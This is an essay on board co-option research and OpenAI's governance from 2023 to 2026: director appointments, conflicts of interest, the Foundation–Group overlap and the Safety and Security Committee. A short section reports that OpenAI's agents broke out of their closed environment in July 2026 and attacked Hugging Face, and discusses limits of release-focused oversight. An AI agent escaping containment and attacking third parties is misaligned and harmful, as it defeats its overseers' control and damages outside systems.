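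A chief executive who is doing well for reasons researchers can't see might gain both more influence over the board and higher pay, and the two would then rise together without either causing the other. Coles and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using the 2002 stock exchange rules, which required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new ones, all of whom joined after the chief executive, so the rules raised co-option at companies that had not planned it.

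The results on pay and dismissal held up, but the one on investment did not. The dismissal result was only marginally significant. The estimated effects on pay and dismissal were about four times as large as before. Coles and colleagues had to adjust for many other governance rules that Congress and the exchanges had changed in 2002, and such a large increase after that adjustment is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

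Vacancies also raise co-option, the share of directors appointed after the chief executive took office, even before the seats are filled. If six directors on a board of nine predate the chief executive and three of those six leave, the co-opted share rises from three of nine to three of six.

| Stage | Directors who predate the chief executive | Co-opted directors | Co-option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 6 | 3 | 33% |
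| Three earlier directors leave | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| The board fills the three seats | 3 | 6 | 67% |

Filling the seats raises co-option further, because a new director always arrives after the chief executive. But the measure records when directors arrived, not who wanted them, so the increase is not a reason for a board worried about supervision to leave its seats empty. A safety specialist whom the other directors had elected to OpenAI's board over Altman's objections would have counted as co-opted, as would a director whom an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, had chosen without consulting the chief executive. Arrival dates are a reasonable stand-in for the chief executive's influence at ordinary listed companies, where chief executives usually have a say in every appointment.

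Other researchers see advantages in co-opted boards. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links them to more innovation, mainly where the co-opted directors are independent. Like Coles and colleagues, it reports that pay and dismissal depend less on performance at these companies, but it presents this as protection for managers who try things that may fail. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, covers both interpretations. They are compatible, since a chief executive who doesn't fear dismissal can experiment more freely, with good or bad results. That freedom is less reassuring when the experiment could harm people outside the company.

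Recent work has mostly added to the case against co-opted boards. Miah (2025), describing joint research on Columbia Law School's blog, reports that companies with such boards have stronger takeover defences, which remove one outside pressure on managers. Co-opted directors also arranged higher pay for managers, and the companies performed poorly. Diversity among directors and managers reduced the harm. The takeover finding has little bearing on OpenAI, where the nonprofit already appoints every director of the business, but the pay finding agrees with earlier work.

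### Why empty seats are hard to see in the data

None of these researchers set out to compare companies that left a seat empty with similar companies that filled it, and the way they record boards makes that comparison difficult. In the co-option study, Coles and colleagues treated the directors standing for election at the annual meeting as the board for the whole year. In their data, a company with nine authorised seats and six directors has a board of six, and a vacancy that begins and ends between two annual meetings does not appear at all.

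Jenter and colleagues deliberately kept treating a German board as large if it fell from 16 members to 15 for one year and then recovered. This was sensible for a study of board size, but it means they treated a year-long vacancy as noise.

Falato and colleagues came closest to measuring vacancies directly. They checked whether companies had replaced a dead director by the next board meeting and within one or two years, and concluded that a death had a lasting effect on the board's committees. They used this to show that the surviving directors had more work, but did not test whether companies that took longer to find a replacement did worse.

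Even that comparison would be flawed, because a sudden death explains why a seat opened but not why it stayed open. A year's delay might reflect a careful search, a shortage of candidates or a quarrel among the directors like the one at OpenAI. A board that can't agree on a new colleague probably disagrees about other things, so it might supervise badly even without the empty seat. To isolate the effect of the vacancy, a researcher would need delays unrelated to the board, such as a chosen candidate falling ill before taking up the post. They would also need to know how many seats each company had authorised, which can be hard to establish, as OpenAI's own documents show.

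### From shareholder value to public risk

Almost all these studies measure effects on shareholders. That is a fair test of a board whose job is to protect shareholders, but OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust exist partly to protect everyone else. The two aims can conflict. If a director who kept persuading colleagues to delay profitable but risky models died, the share price might well rise, and a study like Nguyen and Nielsen's would count the death as a benefit to the company.

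The samples are also a poor match for a self-perpetuating board like that of OpenAI's nonprofit. Most of the studies cover listed companies, where shareholders elect the directors and a falling share price is a public sign of trouble. The nonprofit's board has neither safeguard. Jenter and colleagues included private companies but left out nonprofits and state-owned firms. Research on unfilled seats at charities or public hospitals would be a closer comparison, because those boards also have to judge results that have no market price.

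The evidence on dismissal applies better to AI developers, since every company's board must decide whether to keep the chief executive. But Coles and colleagues measured how boards respond to poor returns, whereas OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in a year of great commercial success because they no longer trusted what he told them. A board that overlooks bad returns may well overlook dishonesty too, but counting departures after a bad year on the stock market doesn't show that.

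Accounting quality may be the most useful of the outcomes these researchers measured. Falato and colleagues, and Masulis and Zhang, both found that accounts became less reliable when directors had too little time. Managers prepare the accounts and directors check them, and safety evidence at an AI developer reaches the board in the same way. Overstretched directors would probably miss more problems in a safety report than in company accounts, because accounts are also subject to outside audits and long-established legal penalties.

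## Who filled OpenAI's seats after 2023, and who chose them?

The deal that returned Sam Altman to OpenAI in November 2023 left the company with three directors. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, kept his seat. Bret Taylor joined as chair, alongside the economist Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Greg Brockman returned to their jobs but did not rejoin the board at that time.

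Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reported that the three directors would appoint up to six more, which would have brought the board to as many as nine, its size in January 2023. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, also gave nine as the likely total. He relayed a report that none of the seats would go to Microsoft or OpenAI's other investors, although Microsoft had wanted one.

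### From three directors to eleven

The board stayed at three for about three and a half months. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman was rejoining the board with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony Corporation; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI called this "a first step towards our commitment to expansion" but did not say how large the board would become.

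That summer OpenAI added two specialists to its board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined on 13 June, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined on 8 August. Kolter was the ninth director, which returned the board to its early 2023 size. On 14 January 2025 OpenAI appointed a tenth, Adebayo Ogunlesi, who runs the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners.

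Two directors then left the board. On 7 May 2025 OpenAI announced that Simo would become its "CEO of Applications", reporting to Altman. She was due to start on 18 August, according to Field (2025), in *Instacart’s former CEO is taking the reins of a big chunk*. The May announcement did not mention what would happen to her seat, but she had left the board by 28 October, when OpenAI completed its restructuring and Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* listed nine directors without her. Summers resigned on 19 November. Two days earlier he had said he was "deeply ashamed" of his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Hutchinson (2025), in *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations*.

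The OpenAI Foundation next added David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American bank BNY, in July 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, followed in September.

| Date | Change | Directors in office |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Taylor and Summers join D'Angelo | 3 |
| 8 March 2024 | Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo join; Altman returns | 7 |
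| 13 June 2024 | Nakasone joins | 8 |
| 8 August 2024 | Kolter joins | 9 |
| 14 January 2025 | Ogunlesi joins | 10 |
| Between May and October 2025 | Simo leaves | 9 |
| 19 November 2025 | Summers leaves | 8 |
| 21 July 2026 | Vélez and Vince join | 10 |
| September 2026 | Christiano joins | 11 |

If Vélez and Vince filled the seats that Simo and Summers left, Summers's seat was empty for eight months and Simo's for between almost nine and a little over fourteen months, depending on when she stopped being a director. Both gaps were shorter than the one that began in 2023. The board fell below nine members when Reid Hoffman left in January or March of that year, and it took between 17 and 19 months to return to nine.

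The later vacancies also changed the balance of power less than the 2023 departures, which had ended the non-employees' majority. Two departures in 2025 took non-employees from nine of ten directors to seven of eight, and Altman remained the only employee on the board. The board was without its only economist for most of a year, but no single absence or change of mind could have given management control.

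### Two vacancies, or a smaller board?

OpenAI's announcements name each new director but never give the number of authorised seats. Its *Our structure* page lists the directors and explains how they control the business, but doesn't give the number either. The only public figure was nine, which journalists reported in November 2023, and the board grew past nine when Ogunlesi joined.

Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the board had any vacancies after Summers left. If it had ten authorised seats, one for each director serving in January 2025, then Vélez and Vince filled two vacancies and the board must have created an eleventh seat for Christiano. If the directors instead cut the number to eight, the board was full all winter and they enlarged it twice in 2026. The board may also have had twelve or more seats throughout. The announcements would have looked the same in each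 case.

On 11 May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* correctly reported that the nonprofit's board had eight directors. That count doesn't show whether two seats were vacant, because the directors could have changed the number of seats without announcing it.

The missing number may affect the quorum, and it also makes it harder for outsiders to put pressure on OpenAI. If OpenAI had said in November 2025 that it had two vacancies, journalists and regulators could have asked every month when it would fill them. Since it had not, they had no deadline to hold it to. Only one appointment had a public deadline. OpenAI had promised that by 28 October 2026 a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano's appointment seems to meet that promise about seven weeks early.

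### The bargain of November 2023

Lawyers at the Musk trial produced a text thread from 21 November 2023, the day OpenAI announced Altman's return. Altman was negotiating the terms and wanted Microsoft executives' views on possible directors. GeekWire published the names after the court released a version with most of the redactions removed.

By that evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was smart but too mercurial and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers and wanted to save the company. He complained about the arrangement and asked whether Microsoft could tolerate it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked permission to phone Summers that night.

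This looks more like a settlement than a list of Altman's friends, since he would hardly have complained about his own first choice. D'Angelo's inclusion is even more striking, because Altman had suggested in April that D'Angelo step down. Taylor, whom Altman had proposed before the crisis, was closer to his own choice.

But Altman had no vote. If OpenAI's 2016 rules still applied, only the four directors in office could elect new ones, so the people who had dismissed Altman formally chose the two newcomers, from a slate he had discussed with OpenAI's largest investor.

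Microsoft's influence is harder to judge. GeekWire names 13 people whom Microsoft executives discussed, besides Altman's three and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who half-jokingly offered to serve. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a long-serving Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed Microsoft steering a charity's board despite having no formal role in it. GeekWire also reported Nadella's testimony that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board was free to ignore it.

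The directors ignored most of Nadella's suggestions, since only one of the 13 ever got a seat. His objections may have mattered more. He objected to Greene and Gordon, and neither joined, though there is no evidence of whether the directors would otherwise have wanted them. Musk's lawyer also asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that he wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

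Microsoft took a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board soon after Altman's return, because it wanted to see how OpenAI made decisions after a crisis that had surprised it. According to the Dutch technology site Tweakers, Microsoft gave up the seat in 2024, saying it no longer needed it because it was confident in OpenAI's direction. Bloomberg had reported that Apple was about to take a similar seat, but sources told the Financial Times that Apple would not use it, and nobody explained why. OpenAI planned to hold regular meetings with partners such as Microsoft and Apple instead.

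Microsoft gave up an observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. An observer isn't a director, so the board did not lose a member, though headlines about Microsoft "giving up its board seat" could suggest it did. Microsoft could no longer regularly follow the directors' discussions, and the directors could speak without their biggest investor listening.

### Who elected the rest

From March 2024 the directors chose their own colleagues, as they had before the crisis, and Altman was one of them again. Sorting the ten non-employee directors of September 2026 by how they reached the board gives a rough idea of how much say he could have had:

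- D'Angelo was a director before the crisis.
- Taylor arrived in the settlement that brought Altman back.
- Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman joined when D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers were the only directors, and none of those three worked for OpenAI.
- Nakasone, Kolter, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince and Christiano joined after Altman had regained his vote.

Altman had at most one vote in seven on each of those last six appointments, so he could not have made any of them alone. But a chief executive can delay an appointment without a majority, as the 2023 dispute over safety specialists showed.

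The directors' connections probably also shaped the choices. Taylor and Simo both sat on the board of the online-shopping company Shopify. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, Vélez worked there early in his career, and Ogunlesi was once its lead director. Boards commonly recruit people their members know, and doing so isn't improper, but it means that new directors tend to come from the same circles as the ones who pick them.

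### Does it matter that nearly everyone arrived after Altman's return?

OpenAI's co-option, the share of directors who joined under the current chief executive, is very high. Nine of the ten non-employee directors (90%) joined during or after the settlement. The share is the same counting from 2019, when Altman first became chief executive, because the tenth, D'Angelo, joined in 2018. For the whole board of eleven, co-option is 91% if Altman counts as co-opted, since he rejoined the board after his return, and 82% if he doesn't. Coles and colleagues found an average of 47% at listed companies.

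D'Angelo is the only non-employee director left from before the crisis, so the co-opted share of n non-employee directors is (n − 1)/n. That share was two thirds in November 2023, when there were three such directors, and it rises with every appointment. It would be 100% if D'Angelo left.

There are good reasons to think the board's scrutiny of Altman has weakened. In May 2025 Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* judged that another dismissal was possible in theory but extremely unlikely, because the board was now "much more tightly under his control". It noted that almost all the directors had changed but gave no example of the new ones deferring to him. Two days after the deal, TechCentral carried a Reuters report in which Mak Yuen Teen, who studies corporate governance at the National University of Singapore, doubted that any board could oversee someone so powerful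 and warned that this one might become a rubber stamp. When the March 2024 appointments came out, Mowshowitz counted Altman as one very solid vote for himself and wanted to know who the other three were.

These were mostly guesses about people who had not yet had to decide anything. It is better established that, among their predecessors, three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman were off the board within a week. Any director now considering the same step knows this, and would have to expect staff and investors to respond as they did before.

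OpenAI has rarely disclosed how its directors voted. In March 2024 it quoted Taylor saying that he and his colleagues had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, and the board was unanimous again on the terms of the 2025 restructuring. A unanimous vote doesn't show whether the directors agreed after a hard argument or simply deferred.

Arrival dates are a poor guide to a chief executive's influence when a crisis has removed most of a board. Altman had limited say in the 2023 choices. He had to accept Summers and keep D'Angelo, who had just voted to dismiss him and then helped choose the next four directors. In 2025, OpenAI also dropped a plan Altman wanted, which would have freed the business from the nonprofit's control. The directors may have resisted him, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining the plan at the time, and their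 scrutiny alone could explain the decision.

Christiano is the best evidence that a director chosen by the sitting board can be critical. OpenAI had considered him and other safety researchers before the crisis but had not appointed them. When he joined, he wrote in a blog post, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all developers by results they can check.

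He is still one of eleven directors. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the rest of the board and the leadership took these issues. That may be a good sign about his colleagues, or it may be what a new director would say regardless.

The board's independence from Altman probably varies by subject. There are strong doubts about its independence on whether to keep him, because a director would have to risk repeating a fight that the last board lost. On safety, the board has more people able to ask hard questions than it had in 2023, and they can do so without challenging Altman's job.

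### What the new directors know

The old board had looked for a safety specialist but failed to agree on one. The table compares the main backgrounds of the six directors in office just before the vote to dismiss Altman with those of the eleven in office in September 2026.

| Background | November 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Sutskever | Kolter, Christiano |
| AI policy | Toner | None |
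| Running technology companies | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley | Altman, D'Angelo, Taylor |
| Finance | None | Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince |
| National security | None | Nakasone |
| Law | None | Seligman |
| Medicine and large charities | None | Desmond-Hellmann |

The board has gained the most expertise in AI research, although the table shows only one more name there. In 2023 the director who knew the most about AI research was Ilya Sutskever, an employee who reported to Altman. Neither of today's two researchers, Kolter and Christiano, is an employee. Kolter has worked on models that are guaranteed not to be fooled by small changes to the input. In 2023 his team also found an automated way to get past the safeguards of large language models. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on training models from people's judgements of their answers,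 a method that most chatbot developers later used.

The first new directors had mostly run large organisations, which was roughly what Nadella had wanted and what several governance specialists had called for during the crisis. Kolter did not join until more than eight months after the settlement, and Christiano joined two years after Kolter.

Since then, the number of directors from finance has grown fastest. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took the appointments of Vélez and Vince as a sign that the company was preparing to go public, possibly in 2027. OpenAI also aims to spend about $600 billion on computing capacity by 2030 (UA.News, *OpenAI infrastructure chief Katti to leave role and become adviser*), and someone on the board should be able to tell whether it can afford to. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. But the three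 directors from finance will be more useful on that question than on whether a model is safe to release.

### Conflicts of interest and the word "independent"

Many of the directors' qualifications come from jobs that also give them an interest in OpenAI's decisions. Vélez's and Vince's companies are OpenAI customers. Ogunlesi invests in infrastructure, which OpenAI is buying or renting on an enormous scale. When OpenAI appointed Kolter, he was also chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup whose potential customers include AI developers. The Information lists Taylor as a co-founder of Sierra, which sells AI customer-service software and so could be OpenAI's customer, its competitor or both. D'Angelo still ran Quora, a conflict of interest that Altman had complained about in 2023.

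None of this shows that a director has put another company first. A director can declare an interest and stay out of the vote, as Altman and Brockman did over the energy contract with Helion. But directors who work in the industry will have to do that more often, leaving fewer people to decide each time. Toner and McCauley, the 2023 directors with the fewest commercial ties, were also the ones critics called inexperienced. A board probably cannot avoid complaints about conflicts of interest and about inexperience at the same time.

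Christiano's main conflict of interest is his work for the US government's AI standards centre, which tests models from leading developers. The OpenAI Foundation said he would stay out of OpenAI matters at the centre and withdraw from all model evaluations, presumably because a director of one developer should not evaluate its rivals' models.

In March 2024 OpenAI announced that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and adopted new governance guidelines, without describing the changes. Its standard for independence has evidently tightened since 2023, when Altman supposedly met it, but the board has not explained how it applied that standard to each director.

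Vélez and Vince might well pass even the stricter LegalTech News test, because customers pay OpenAI rather than being paid by it. But a bank that builds its products on OpenAI's models has a reason to stay on good terms with the managers who set the prices it pays, and a test limited to payments to the director does not cover that.

Simo was a non-employee director for at least a year before she took a job under Altman, the chief executive she had been supervising. A director who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the person offering it, and OpenAI did not say when she and Altman began to discuss it. Ordinary tests of independence look at past and present ties, so they would not have covered a possible future job until she accepted it. She moved to an adviser's role in July 2026, less than a year after starting the job.

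## Can OpenAI's nonprofit check a company run by nearly the same directors?

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N shares, which let it choose and replace the company's directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares.

The Foundation has mostly used this power to appoint its own directors to the Group's board. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors make up the entire Group board, if nobody has left since September 2026. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, have no vote at the Group. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano had joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation called him a non-voting observer at the Group in its own notice.

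### Directors who would have to replace themselves

OpenAI's Foundation and Group have nearly the same directors, so when the Foundation's board decides whether to hire or fire Group directors, it is mostly deciding about its own members. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article published in the newsletter Obsolete on the day of the restructuring, reported Page Hedley's view that this overlap significantly undermines the Foundation's power over the Group's board. Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise the Not For Private Gain campaign against the company's original plan.

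Hedley and three co-signatories set out the argument more fully in Not For Private Gain's statement the following month. A Foundation director owes a duty to the charity's mission and to the public, but the same person, as a Group director, also has shareholders to consider. The signatories doubted that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could always keep track of which role they were in. If most of the directors came to side with the company, the power to replace Group directors would be "effectively meaningless" as a check.

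The power would still protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft, so management could benefit from it even if the Foundation never used it for the mission. The statement cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk.

Suppose directors who sit on both boards vote the same way on each, and the Foundation can replace Group directors by simple majority. The Foundation could then overrule a majority of the Group's board only if enough directors who sit only on the Foundation's board sided with the minority to change the result.

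| Date | Foundation directors | Group directors | Votes needed at the Foundation | Group majority the Foundation could overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Summers left, November 2025 | 8 | 7 | 5 | None |
| After Vélez and Vince joined, July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 6 | None |
| After Christiano joined, September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 5–4 |

For almost a year, Kolter's extra vote could not have changed the result against a Group majority. Kolter and Christiano together can, but only if the Group splits five to four and both of them back the four. The four would then have to vote to remove colleagues they meet at every Group board meeting. (The numbers are a little different for dismissing the chief executive, because of the Group's two-thirds rule.)

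### Why have the same people on both boards?

OpenAI says the two boards share nearly all their directors because it wants the mission and commercial success to advance together and wants to avoid "fragmented governance". It doesn't elaborate, but there is a reasonable case for overlap.

The best argument for overlapping boards is probably that directors who sit on the Group's board hear about products, budgets and accidents directly. A separate Foundation board would depend on what the Group chose to pass on, which was roughly Helen Toner's complaint about Altman before 2023. The attorneys general saw the same difficulty with Kolter, so their conditions let him attend every Group board and committee meeting and receive everything the Group's directors regularly get, plus any further material they receive on safety and security.

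Two wholly separate boards could also quarrel, and managers would then have to work out whose instructions to follow.

The conflict of loyalties is also limited, because the Group's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. On those issues a director has the same legal duty on both boards. Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete's author that the outcome was better than he had expected. He thought the Foundation directors' duty to the mission partly made up for the overlap, because it gave the attorneys general a continuing means of enforcement.

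That argument works only for decisions that count as safety and security. Everything the Safety and Security Committee does counts, but lobbying isn't explicitly included, which the Not For Private Gain signatories regretted. Large purchases probably don't count either. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from around the restructuring's first anniversary, lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. It also reports that Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Directors with an interest can stay out of a vote, but the disinterested Group directors can weigh shareholders' interests in a contract like this, and almost everyone at the Foundation who could object also sits on the Group's board.

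Separating the two boards completely would not remove the financial pressure. Directors who sit only on the Foundation's board owe nothing to the Group's shareholders, but they still help to run a charity whose wealth depends on the Group's share price. The Foundation owns a large stake in the Group and will receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Not For Private Gain signatories worried that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, which might affect its decisions on releasing models.

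### Conditions on who sits where

Before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring, the attorneys general of both states obtained commitments about board seats. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General's Office (2025), the more detailed of the two, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee must sit only on the Foundation's board, as Kolter does. A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, and the Group must have three committees made up entirely of independent directors: audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

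The Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and its own board decides which directors count as independent. The California agreement rules out employees and managers, along with anyone who, "in the determination of the PBC Board", has a relationship that could compromise their judgement. Obsolete pointed out that Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and D'Angelo run businesses that buy from OpenAI or stand to gain from its growth. Counting Altman, the independence of four of the Group's eight directors at the time was open to doubt.

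David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are OpenAI customers, would also fail the strict test. Six of the nine Group directors would then fail it, and only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman would pass, two fewer than the requirement. By its own determination, the Group can easily meet the requirement, since eight of the nine are not employees.

The Group's committees do keep Altman out of decisions about his own pay. Vince is to chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The nominating committee matters less than it would at an ordinary company, because the Foundation's board appoints the Group's directors. Altman votes on that board, and the agreement doesn't require the Foundation to have a nominating committee without him.

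The training has a similar weakness. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, so a company employee helps teach the directors when to put the charity first.

Outside supervision comes mainly from the attorneys general. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet California's office twice a year, and senior Group managers must be available every quarter. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute over the agreement, and neither side can end it alone.

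### Did Christiano's appointment satisfy both states?

Both states set a deadline of 28 October 2026 for a second Foundation-only director, though their wording differs slightly. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a commitment to have "at least two directors", including the committee chair, who do not serve on the Group's board. Kolter and Christiano both qualify, so OpenAI met Delaware's condition.

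Under California's agreement, "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the chair, is to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" means a director when the year runs out, but not if it means a director when the parties signed in October 2025. Under the second reading, one of the directors on both boards would have had to give up a Group seat, and there is no sign that anyone did.

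The stricter reading better fits OpenAI's statement that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board. That wording implies a director leaving the company's board, which Christiano had never joined.

The looser reading is still more likely in practice. The two attorneys general worked together on the restructuring, and Delaware asked only for a set number of Foundation-only directors. Not For Private Gain treated the two clauses as the same requirement and urged OpenAI to fill the seat with a new, independent director with relevant expertise. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, "but just barely". It still counted two Foundation-only directors out of eleven around the anniversary, and California does not seem to have objected.

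Adding Christiano, a newcomer, strengthened the Foundation's vote more than moving an existing director off the Group's board would have. That move alone would have left ten Foundation directors, eight of them also on the Group's board. The two Foundation-only directors would have needed four of those eight for a majority, so they could have broken a tie at the Group but not overruled a majority. Doing both would have left eleven Foundation directors, three of them not on the Group's board, and those three could have joined a minority of three at the Group to overrule the other five.

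Neither state's published terms set a time limit for replacing a Foundation-only director who leaves. If Kolter resigned, Christiano would be the only sitting director eligible to chair the committee, unless someone gave up a Group seat. If Christiano resigned, the Foundation would again have only one Foundation-only director, and it could argue that it had already met the deadline.

### The Safety and Security Committee

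The Foundation checks the Group most directly through a committee rather than the full board. OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Taylor as chair and D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman as members (OpenAI, 2024). Nakasone joined in June. At that stage the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman, as chief executive, was helping to review the safety of his own company.

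That changed in September 2024, after the committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's practices. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee with Kolter as chair. Altman left the committee, according to Morris's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (2024). The Decoder names the other members as D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Christiano joined in September 2026, bringing the total to five, assuming that none of the other four had left.

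The committee has unusually strong formal powers for a group of part-time directors. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk before releasing a model, or stop the release, even when the model is within the company's own risk limits. The Foundation and the Group also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

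Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee was "not just talking about existential concerns". It also looks at security and at harm to chatbot users' mental health.

The full extent of the powers is not public. California's agreement refers to a written consent that the nonprofit's directors signed on 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain asked for it in November 2025. The agreement quotes one phrase, about safety processes in "model development and deployment". Development should include models that only OpenAI's staff use, but it is unclear from the phrase whether the committee must approve such use beforehand or can only review it afterwards.

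### Two formal delays

Most of what outsiders know about the committee's decisions comes from Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the trial live for The Verge, reported that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". According to a longer extract that Not For Private Gain published in September, he added that the committee had often asked for more data before its final review and that this had also delayed models. He said nobody at OpenAI had pushed back.

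Kolter's sworn testimony about the delays is the best evidence that the committee does something. It was also useful to OpenAI in defending itself against the claim that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and Kolter had no obvious reason to make the committee sound timid. Neither he nor OpenAI has publicly named the models, the dates, the length of the delays or the risks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or asked for an extra week of testing.

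The absence of pushback is also hard to interpret, because managers may respect the committee or it may have asked only for delays that did little harm to the business. Refusing to approve a major model just before a rival's launch would be a much harder test, and there is no public record of such a refusal.

### The 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of the closed environment they were running in and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No public account explains what the Safety and Security Committee knew beforehand or did afterwards. In September, Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, that Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent incidents. OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of its approach to safety.

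According to the same report, the committee has the final say on releasing new models, including Astra, which OpenAI had released the week before. If that is right, the committee presumably cleared Astra less than two months after the break-in became public. It may have had good reasons, such as new safeguards, but it has not explained them.

Not For Private Gain put the break-in first among its warning signs that the nonprofit might not be supervising the Group independently. The break-in suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the committee could have acted privately. It does show a limit of a check that applies mainly when OpenAI releases something. OpenAI was running these agents itself, and they did their damage without any decision to release them to customers. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* similarly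 argued that most of the catastrophic risk comes from training and internal use. The committee's remit covers development, but every intervention Kolter described to the court was about a release.

The visible pressure on OpenAI after the break-in came from outside the Foundation. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. This fits Markov's view that regulators make up for some of the overlap in directors. But the regulators acted after the harm, whereas the committee could have acted before it.

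### Five directors and a company of thousands

The committee bases its decisions on what managers tell it. The Decoder reported in 2024 that senior management would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. Kolter told the court that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, and he listed their teams, including Preparedness, which handled the company's framework for severe risks. OpenAI later dissolved that team and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an August entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry's summary puts the decision after the break-in, while *OpenAI Report Card* puts it just before. The work may continue elsewhere in the company, but the committee lost an obvious group to question about it.

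Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that part-time directors could not realistically supervise a company with thousands of employees unless they had full-time staff and outside experts of their own. The California agreement obliges the Group to lend the Foundation whatever employees, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if they disagree. It does not require the Foundation to staff the committee properly, though *OpenAI Report Card* says it does. The right to borrow these resources is useful, but someone at the Foundation has to use it, and borrowed employees would still have careers at the Group.

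The Foundation has hired staff, mostly to give money away. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists five appointments in March. Two came from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, leads grants on AI resilience, and Anna Makanju was a vice president. None of the five jobs, as Observer describes them, is to support the committee. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director. Not For Private Gain had called for that post to go to someone independent of the Group who could oversee its safety decisions.

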